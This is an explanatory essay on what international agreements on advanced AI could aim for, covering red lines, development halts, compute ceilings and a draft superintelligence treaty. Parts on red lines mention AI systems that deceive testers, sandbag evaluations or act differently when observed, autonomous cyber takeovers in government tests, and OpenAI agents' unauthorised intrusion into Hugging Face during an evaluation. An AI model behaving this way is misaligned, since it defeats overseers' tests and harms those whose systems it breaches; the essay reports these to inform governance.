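# What international agreements on advanced AI could be for: goals from red lines to benefit sharing

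## What an international agreement on AI is and what it can be for

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between states about how they, and the companies in their territory, will develop or use AI. One example would be a treaty that bans artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to prevent it from ever being built. Another would be a hotline on which governments warn each other of AI incidents, so that an accident with existing technology doesn't turn into a conflict. A state could sensibly want one of these agreements and refuse the other. Nobody can therefore judge whether an agreement on AI would be a good idea, or whether rival powers would ever sign it, without knowing what it is for.

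### The basic terms

International relations researchers use the term "regime", which is broader than "agreement". Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined an international regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. In a regime for AI, principles would be beliefs about facts, causes and what is right, such as the belief that people could lose control of a very capable system. Norms would be standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, such as a duty not to build systems that nobody can control. Rules would be specific instructions to do or not do something, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run. Decision-making procedures would be the practices by which members make and carry out collective choices, such as a yearly vote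 on the ceiling.

Krasner held that a change of rules or procedures leaves a regime in place, while a change of principles or norms turns it into a different regime. Governments can disagree about which has happened, even when they are reading the same text. In his example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade came to allow special treatment for poorer countries. Industrialised states regarded this as a temporary departure from a regime of equal treatment, while speakers for the Third World regarded it as a move to a regime of redistribution. An agreement on AI could easily cause the same kind of disagreement, with one party seeing a limit as a pause for safety and another seeing it as a freeze on the ranking of powers.

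A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, and it may be one part of a regime. In a survey of research on regimes, Levy, Young and Zürn noted that nearly all environmental regimes include at least one formal agreement. A political commitment is a public undertaking by states that does not bind them legally. A document's name does not settle which kind it is, as Gautier, the Registrar of the International Court of Justice, pointed out in a paper for the Council of Europe. Lawyers are still working out how to distinguish the two, and a special rapporteur of the United Nations International Law Commission has taken up the question as the first substantive issue in a study of non-binding agreements. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, observed that many AI initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad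 principles.

A state that has accepted an agreement is a party to it, and other states are non-parties. A treaty binds only its parties, but its terms can be written with non-parties in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft ban under which only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence in non-party states.

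Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People also use the term for any system above a fixed level of danger, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The definition affects how much an agreement has to cover. Under the first definition, an agreement covers a few systems, which change each year. Under the second, the number of systems it covers grows every year because the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems matter.

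Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use it as a first filter, applying rules only to models above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a class of "systemic risk". Compute is a convenient measure because more of it has tended to bring more capability, and because chips are physical objects that an inspector can find and count. But it is only a proxy for danger, which nobody can yet measure directly.

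Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Experts disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

### Goals, and the things that serve them

An agreement's goal is the state of the world that the parties want it to bring about. Goals are easy to confuse with the obligations, verification and institutions that support them. An obligation is what each party must do or not do. Verification is the collection of evidence that lets parties judge whether others comply. An institution is a standing body that carries out some of the agreement's tasks, such as inspecting sites or settling disputes.

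The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 has all of these. In outline, it is a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, states with nuclear weapons agree to pursue negotiations on disarmament, and all parties keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The goal of the non-proliferation part is that no further state gets nuclear weapons. It obliges states without them not to acquire them, and states that have them not to transfer them "to any recipient whatsoever" or help others make them. Verification consists largely of inspections by an international institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

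An agreement can fall short of its goal even when its members comply with it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 190 states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan first demonstrated nuclear weapons after the treaty had entered into force. Neither broke the NPT, since neither had accepted it, but nuclear weapons still spread, which the treaty exists to prevent.

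An institution is also separable from the purpose it serves. The IAEA dates from 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Maas and Villalobos (2023) recount in *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies. It adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation after 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. It also has a nuclear fuel bank, which supports access to the technology. Much of the literature that Maas and Villalobos cover calls for some sort of "IAEA for AI". Such a call doesn't specify whether the agency's inspectors would enforce a ban, certify safety practices or keep the technology from spreading.

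States can even share an obligation without sharing a goal. Finke lists several reasons why governments might accept the same limit on AI: autonomous systems that could cause human extinction, the failure of mutual deterrence, catastrophic misuse such as an engineered pandemic, and rising unemployment. Suppose one state signs a ceiling on training compute because it fears loss of control, and another signs because it fears for jobs. Both could comply for years. But they would disagree about keeping the ceiling if researchers announced a convincing method for keeping AI under control, because the method would not protect jobs.

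### Why states might need an agreement at all

Several governments regulate AI at home. One reason to also seek an international agreement is that the harms can cross borders. A state with strict laws is still exposed to a pathogen that someone designed with AI in a state with lax ones, or to a system that escaped control there. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) distinguishes accidents and misuse from structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the surroundings and incentives in which people act. Domestic law can hold a culprit to account for misuse, and an accident may have a negligent engineer behind it. With structural risks there may be nobody to blame, because harm can result even when each actor responds sensibly to what the others are doing.

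Competition between states is the main example, and game theory gives it a precise form. Take two states, each of which can race to build advanced AI or hold back. Suppose each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, like this:

1. it races and the rival holds back;
2. both hold back;
3. both race;
4. it holds back and the rival races.

Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (the first outcome instead of the second) or races (the third instead of the fourth). So both race and end up with the third outcome, although both prefer the second. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Krasner gives as the classic case in which a regime can have an effect, because separate calculations of self-interest cannot reach the result that both sides prefer. Scher and Thiergart give a reason to think AI fits this pattern: the developer keeps the benefits of greater capability, while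 the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity.

This ranking is an assumption, though, and the case for an agreement changes with it. If both governments believe that a race ends in disaster, outcomes three and four change places, and holding back alone becomes better than racing together. The danger is then that each side keeps going in the hope that the other will give way, as in the game of chicken. If a government cares only about its lead, there is no case for an agreement. Krasner thought regimes have no role where states try to maximise the difference between their own gains and those of others. He cited the political scientist Robert Jervis on how few regimes exist in security, where states come closest to competing in this way. A leading state that sees AI purely as a struggle for primacy has no reason to accept a limit, even one that also slows its rival, because the limit could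 only leave it with a smaller lead than it expected.

Even governments that would gladly hold back together can't be sure what their rivals are doing. AI chips look much like other computer hardware from a distance, and Scher and Thiergart think that secret data centres may be hard to detect. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing has to plan for the worst. An agreement with inspections can give governments some evidence, so that they don't have to rely only on each other's promises.

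Maas and Villalobos list alternatives to a new agreement, including domestic rules that reach abroad (export controls, for example) and the use of existing international law. Scher and Thiergart concede that cooperation may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States keeps its lead through strong controls on chip exports and very strong security around its models. It could then regulate the most advanced models through domestic law. That is a real alternative, but it depends on the size of the lead, and Finke uses an estimate that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. It would also require every other country to trust the United States to regulate.

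### What the surveys count as a purpose

Several authors have listed what international arrangements on AI should do. Their lists overlap considerably but answer different questions, which explains much of the confusion between goals and means.

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building; political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; international joint research; and distribution of benefits or access. They give each model a "function", meaning its purpose or role, which is close to a goal, but they are classifying institutions. The function of the enforcement model, for example, is to prevent the "production, proliferation, or irresponsible deployment" of a dangerous technology, which combines three goals.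 A ban, a barrier against spread and a safety standard fall under the same model because all three may need inspectors, though a state may want only one of them. The review also leaves out treaties that work through mutual expectation, without any organisation.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick give a shorter list of four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing access and benefits, and promoting collective security. They expect a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping arrangements with different members, to perform these functions rather than any single body. They do not list a ban on superintelligence as a separate function. The closest item is preparing for existential risks from artificial general intelligence, which they include under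 collective security along with deterring destabilising uses.

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides the subject into seven "building blocks": red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The last two are means rather than goals, since they could support either a red line or a benefit-sharing scheme. The Institute presents benefit sharing as worthwhile in itself but also expects many countries to make it a condition of joining, so it may be a goal for some parties and a means of securing agreement for others.

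Scher and Thiergart's labels are the most likely to mislead readers, because their three "policy goals" are all verification tasks: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that a test of a model is authentic. They say they chose these three to illustrate the available methods, not because they are the most desirable. They also name more ambitious aims, including a global pause until AI safety is much better understood, and a rule that all frontier development follow a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe).

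*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) lists "levers" for international regimes, nearly all of them means, such as norm-setting, confidence-building measures, arbitration, inspections and sanctions. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention only ends: stability, risk management and a fair distribution of the technology's benefits. They observe that one regime can serve several of these ends at once, as the nuclear regime both supports stability and spreads the benefits of nuclear energy.

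| Purpose | Maas and Villalobos | Carnegie Endowment | Future of Life Institute | Scher and Thiergart | Goal or means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit or halt dangerous AI | Part of enforcement | No separate entry | Red lines | Global pause, as a further aim | Goal |
| Make continued development safe | Norm-setting; policy coordination; part of enforcement | Norms and standards | Safety standards | Safety cases, as a further aim | Goal |
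| Stop dangerous AI from spreading | Part of enforcement | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry | Goal |
| Keep the peace, handle emergencies | Stabilisation and emergency response | Collective security | Emergency response | No separate entry | Goal |
| Reassure rivals about their security | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry | No separate entry | Goal |
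| Share the gains | Distribution of benefits or access | Access and benefits | Benefit sharing | Outside its scope | Goal, and an inducement to join |
| Build shared knowledge | Scientific consensus; joint research | Scientific understanding | Technical cooperation | No separate entry | Mostly means |
| Check compliance | Part of enforcement | No separate entry | Compliance mechanisms | All three "policy goals" | Means |
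| Set up bodies to do the work | The basis of the whole list | Regime complex | Institutional arrangements | No separate entry | Means |

All three broad lists include safety standards, peace and emergencies, and sharing the gains. This overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent, because they draw largely on the same discussion. The Future of Life Institute says it drew its blocks from earlier comparative work, with Maas and Villalobos among the main sources, and Villalobos now leads the institute's work on multilateral governance. Klein and Patrick consolidated proposals already in circulation.

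The empty row is for reassuring a state that a rival's AI will not be used to dominate it, which none of the four treats as a separate goal. Maas and Villalobos do mention alliances with security guarantees, but only among the models they set aside because hardly anyone proposes them for AI. This reassurance could well be the first thing a government that is falling behind wants from an agreement.

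### Eight goals and three questions

With the means taken out, and with the wider headings split where states could want one half without the other, eight goals remain. Each describes a state of the world:

- Red lines: nobody builds or uses AI in certain ways, or with certain capabilities, whatever the benefits.
- Halt: AI capabilities do not advance beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met.
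- Common safety standards: development continues, and developers in all the parties take at least the same precautions.
- Non-proliferation: dangerous capabilities that some already have do not reach further states or private groups.
- Balance-of-power guarantee: AI development does not much change the relative power of the major states.
- Sovereignty guarantee: no state's AI threatens another's independence or deterrent, even if relative power shifts.
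- Strategic stability: rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons.
- Benefit sharing: money, access to AI systems or the means to build them reach states that would otherwise get less.

The designers of an agreement have to decide how long a restriction should last and how hard it should be to undo, and these questions are most pressing for red lines and halts.

Three questions apply to each goal: what would count as success, who would gain or lose, and what the parties would have to check. The NPT shows why success should not be measured by the number of signatures or the record of compliance. A limit that greatly burdens a leading developer may barely affect a country without an AI industry, so the two will bargain differently. The parties often cannot directly check whether a goal has been met. Scher and Thiergart would ideally restrict dangerous development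 itself, perhaps by requiring an internationally approved safety case, but they propose limiting training compute because the science of AI safety cannot yet support judgements about which development is dangerous. A state could use better algorithms to build something dangerous while staying under the compute limit, and inspectors would report full compliance.

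## Red lines on what AI may do or be able to do

A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that an agreement forbids outright, whatever its benefits. Under a safety standard, by contrast, a developer may go ahead with something dangerous after taking enough precautions. Governments already accept outright bans on some weapons. For example, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not keep chemical weapons, however safely they store them.

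### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The same worry can lead to a ban on a use, a behaviour or a capability. These terms come from *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a February 2026 report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit.

A red line on use limits what people do with AI, for example by banning its use to single out individuals for their political beliefs. Proof of a breach would come from evidence of people's conduct, such as an agency's contracts, its lists of targets or testimony from officials. Examining the software would show little, because a program that sorts photographs of demonstrators can also sort holiday photographs.

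A red line on behaviour limits what a system does, whether or not anyone told it to do it. One example would be a ban on systems copying themselves to other computers without permission. A log of one confirmed case would prove a breach without anyone having to show intent, but only after the breach had happened.

A red line on capability limits what a system could do, even if it never does it. For example, an agreement could ban any system able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The evidence would come from tests, ideally before release. To assess a different danger, the manipulation of people, The Future Society's report recommends "uplift studies", which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what AI achieves by itself. The same method would suit weapons. But it is much easier to show that a system has a capability than that it lacks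 one, because testers who don't find a capability may simply have given up too early.

The choice also determines who bears the burden. A red line on use restricts customers, including governments, but leaves developers free to build and sell. If the line is on capability instead, it stops developers before anyone has done harm, and everyone loses the good uses as well as the bad ones.

### The five lines of the Beijing statement

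In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists, proposed five red lines as a start. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has these conditions:

- Replication and self-improvement: a system must not have the ability to make copies of itself, or to make itself better, "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
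- Power seeking: no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should have the ability to carry out "autonomously" any cyberattack that causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
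- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

In the original wording, the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception all contain the words "be able to", so read literally they forbid capabilities. The line on power seeking forbids only behaviour, so a system that could seize power but never tries would comply. The weapons line is harder to classify because it depends on what people can do with the system's help. A developer might meet it by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, without removing the dangerous knowledge.

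Suppose a manager approves a plan for an AI system to improve itself, and the system then does all the work without human help. Whether it crosses the line depends on whether the scientists meant to require both approval and assistance, or thought either would be enough.

The red line against deception is needed to check compliance with all the others. If a system can hide what it is able to do, a clean test result on weapons or cyberattacks is weak evidence that it lacks those capabilities.

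The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate", through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. Inconclusive results would therefore count as a failure. They wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's regulations pass an international audit. They also wanted testers to have working methods before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing a line.

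### The Global Call and the Athens proposals

The Beijing scientists could not bind anyone. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations (UN) General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. It called for the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", and for the agreement to build on existing global frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments.

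The Call lists dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and mass unemployment, but does not specify the red lines. Some of these dangers are hard to turn into prohibitions. A government can forbid AI from helping to engineer a pathogen, but it is unclear what it would forbid to prevent mass unemployment.

The Future Society, which co-launched the Call, looked for more precise wording at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries identified seven areas for red lines. The specific lines within those areas had notable support in the discussion groups but not full consensus. The table gives one line from each area, and the last column is an interpretation rather than the experts' own label.

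| Area | A line that participants discussed | Mainly a limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No public release of systems that can shift beliefs on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy | Capability |
| Loss of control | No system changes its own internal parameters in real time without human control | Behaviour |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | No answers that help malicious actors develop such weapons | Behaviour |
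| Cyber-offensive capabilities | No deployment of models that can communicate in hidden codes | Capability |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | Use |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | No attacks on people without meaningful human control | Use |
| Human rights and justice | No criminal sentences decided by AI | Use |

The cyber entry is surprising because it doesn't limit AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is what the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid. Neither does the other line that participants discussed in that area, which would restrict outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure.

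Participants saw the best prospects for red lines on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where treaties already exist. Several preferred to have courts interpret those treaties as covering AI, because a new treaty might be weaker. For red lines in general, they broadly agreed that harmonising rules step by step, through public procurement, financing conditions and sector regulations, was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. The Future Society reported these views five months after helping to launch a call for an international agreement.

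### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments had not met the Call's request by the start of December 2026. They had issued several declarations that autumn, but none was an operational agreement on red lines.

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 political leaders had endorsed it at that point, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France had not. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.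 Their call is not binding and does not define those thresholds.

That same week, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect recalled the Call's deadline, which was three months away. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged all governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now".

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The evaluations are to focus especially on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and developers committed to setting up ways to interrupt their models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc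 reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The commitments are useful, but they mostly concern measuring and reporting danger, so they are closer to a common safety standard than to a red line.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him calling on them to "begin discussions". Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* noted that the summit's declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Presidents Trump and Xi have a separate bilateral understanding on military decisions.

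The last event on The Future Society's list for 2026 was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Three weeks before the summit, states had not begun to negotiate an enforceable agreement, so a two-day meeting was very unlikely to produce one.

### The argument for red lines and the objections to it

Advocates of red lines argue that governments should set limits on AI in advance, because some harms are irreversible and punishing someone afterwards would not undo them. AI also improves gradually, they argue, so the point of no return may pass unnoticed. They also argue that a clear limit is easier to agree on than a full set of rules.

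The claim about irreversible harm is the strongest of these. An escaped pathogen cannot be recalled, and some decisions about software are also irreversible. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its internal parameters are public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer of such a model permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw it.

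The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to ban AI capabilities themselves, but it justifies a ban only if the capabilities do little good. Many are dual-use, which is a reason to ban only certain uses. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program helps both the criminal who wants to exploit it and the owner who wants to repair it. A ban on that skill would take it away from defenders in the states that comply, while attackers in non-party states might keep it. A ban on criminal use would let defenders keep the skill, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. The dual-use objection has little force against a line such as the one on autonomous nuclear launch, because a system that could start a nuclear war by itself would do little good.

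Recent cyber tests partly support the claim about gradual progress. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Such steady growth has no natural point at which to stop. Two newer models then far exceeded the trend, so a system can also jump past a threshold between tests.

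If there is no natural stopping point, however, any line will look arbitrary. The Athens participants raised this problem with a line on self-improvement, because developers already use AI to build better AI. A line can also be drawn much too early. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse, and a permanent ban at that level would have ruled out most of what people now use AI for.

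Measurement is an even harder problem. The Future Society's report describes advanced systems that act differently when they know someone is observing them, and also covers "sandbagging", which usually means deliberately doing badly on a test. Both would tend to make a system look safer than it is, so a test can give good evidence that a system has crossed a line but only weak evidence that it has not. The Beijing line on deception addresses this, but a system that deceives well would also pass a test for deception.

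Autonomous weapons show that even a clear red line can be hard to agree on. A rule that a machine may not decide to kill a person is about as clear as a red line gets. States began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN Foundation's Renata Dwan tells Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Twelve years later there was no treaty, and shortly before the Barbados summit states only extended the talks to 2028. On 24 November 2026, Guterres was still asking them to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Some other red lines may be easier to agree on, because armies want autonomous weapons, whereas no government wants to lose control of an AI system.

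Dwan also recalls that during earlier UN negotiations, some developing countries were suspicious of the topic of safety and asked whether it was a way to deny them the technology. Countries that have not yet built a capability may well suspect the same of a ban on it.

When governments do agree on a red line quickly, it may be because the wording is vague. Everyone can oppose a system that "unduly" increases its power or "substantially" helps weapon designers. But to apply the ban, someone has to decide how much power is undue, how much help is substantial, and which tests count. Governments then have to write much of the detailed rulebook anyway, as annexes and definitions. Agreeing on the red line first still has some value because it settles the purpose of those annexes, but it postpones the harder negotiation.

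Finally, a red line is useless if governments ignore violations. The state whose company crosses it first is likely to gain the most from doing so, at least if that state sees AI as a race. The Athens participants expected governments and companies to use national security as an excuse and to pass off superficial human oversight as compliance. Today's limits are also easy to change. CeSIA and its partners complain that AI companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want a common threshold verified by an independent party.

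### Has AI crossed the line on cyberattacks?

The Beijing line on cyberattacks is a good test because the AI Security Institute has measured something close to it. The Institute built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. To take over the network entirely, a model has to complete 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers give the model initial access and instruct it to attack. It then works alone, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

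Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, according to the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, completing 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Institute's May report raised that count to 3 and included a newer version of Mythos Preview.

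| Model | Report | Complete runs | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | Average of 16 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Average of 22 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | None reported | Got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
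| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | July 2026 | None reported | Got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the table is a poor guide to which model is better. It is still useful for judging whether a model can do the task at all, because one complete run is enough to show that it can.

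Under the capability reading, which is the literal one, AI has probably crossed the Beijing line. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems autonomously once someone has gained access to the network. A complete takeover of such a company's systems could easily cause serious financial losses. One reason for doubt is that the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so the Institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Another is that people chose the target and gave the model access to the network, so it might not count as acting "autonomously". But the Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on the developer, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could convincingly show that this model has not crossed the line.

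The behaviour reading requires a system to have carried out a harmful attack on its own. The Institute's tests can't show this, since the model followed instructions inside a simulation and nobody lost any money. Evidence would have to come from real incidents, such as the unauthorised intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. That intrusion crosses the line only if it caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the statement does not define how large a loss must be to count as serious.

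Under the use reading, people cross the red line by using AI to carry out such attacks. A government laboratory testing a model on its own network is plainly not a breach. To establish a breach, investigators would have to trace a real attack to an attacker and then show that the AI carried it out with little human help. The results in the table can't show whether a breach has occurred.

The sentence in the statement has probably been breached on one reading, but it is unclear whether it has been on the other two. A government that had accepted the capability version in 2024 would have had to act against Mythos Preview in April 2026. No government had accepted it, so none was obliged to act. Britain responded by advising organisations to improve their security.

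It may also be too late for a capability line on cyberattacks at this level. The Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that gap held, models as capable as the first version of Mythos Preview would have become freely available between August and November 2026. The Institute warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability, so this could take longer. Once such a model is public, no agreement can recall it, and governments can only set lines on use and behaviour.

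CeSIA and its partners now focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. They hope to set a common threshold before any system crosses it. But they ask governments to limit self-improvement only "until it can be done safely", so their proposal is, strictly speaking, a conditional halt on one kind of development rather than a red line.

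## Halting or capping development until it is judged safe

A halt, which keeps AI from advancing beyond a stated level, stops developers much earlier than a red line does. A red line against superintelligence would ban building it but allow everything short of it. A halt also bans work that may be harmless in itself, because nobody knows which step towards superintelligence will be the dangerous one.

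The red line in the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids armies from using lasers designed to blind people and forbids states from transferring them, but it doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. This gap is tolerable because a laser blinds people only when somebody fires it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a stricter draft treaty, because a single accident with artificial superintelligence (ASI) might be impossible to undo. Its parties would promise not to build ASI and not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI".

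Pacing means slowing development without setting a ceiling. Developers still reach the same capabilities, only later, and safety researchers use the extra time. A halt is probably easier to check than pacing, because a single training run above the ceiling is a breach. To show that a country is developing AI too fast, inspectors would need at least two measurements and an agreed speed limit. The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stop only the development that auditors find too risky, so it is closer to a common safety standard.

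### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A halt relies on training compute as a criterion even more than other agreements do, because inspectors have to refuse a training run before it starts. A developer can estimate a run's compute in advance, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, as Scher and colleagues point out. Testing the system after training is too late if the agreement is meant to prevent it from being built.

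This measure misses other advances besides better algorithms. Researchers may let a finished model calculate for longer on each question, as OpenAI did with its o-series models. They may also replace deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which frontier AI now depends, with a method that needs far fewer chips.

A compute ceiling can also restrict harmless work, such as training a system to drive cars, which may need a lot of compute without bringing superintelligence any closer. The draft therefore lets some projects, such as those on self-driving vehicles and medical technology, exceed the ceiling under supervision.

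### The limits in the draft agreement

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. They published it in November 2025 as an example of what governments could sign, and describe its numbers as best guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

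| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report them in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Groups of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep them in declared facilities, open to inspection |

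An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. States would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and move them into declared sites. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

Developers had already trained models above the ceiling. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. Under the ceiling, a company could not repeat any of these runs, although none was the largest of its time. By mid-2025, there were between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The ceiling is also a tenth of the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk", which triggers duties for developers rather than a prohibition.

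Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap existing warships, but their draft doesn't require anyone to scrap a model. Many older models have public weights, so the draft lets people keep using them. The separate limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to those models.

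The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members. Either country could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it.

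The same two countries would decide on individual training runs. Every run above 10²² FLOP, in any member state, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The inspectors would check the developer's code against a list of permitted techniques. A university in India training a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²² FLOP would need both approvals. Because this gives two governments so much power, it would probably be one of the hardest clauses for other countries to accept. MIRI defends the arrangement by arguing that the United States and China already lead in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

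Finally, the draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. Such a ban is unusual for a treaty, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include the ban because the limits on compute would not last long without it.

### What sixteen chips can do

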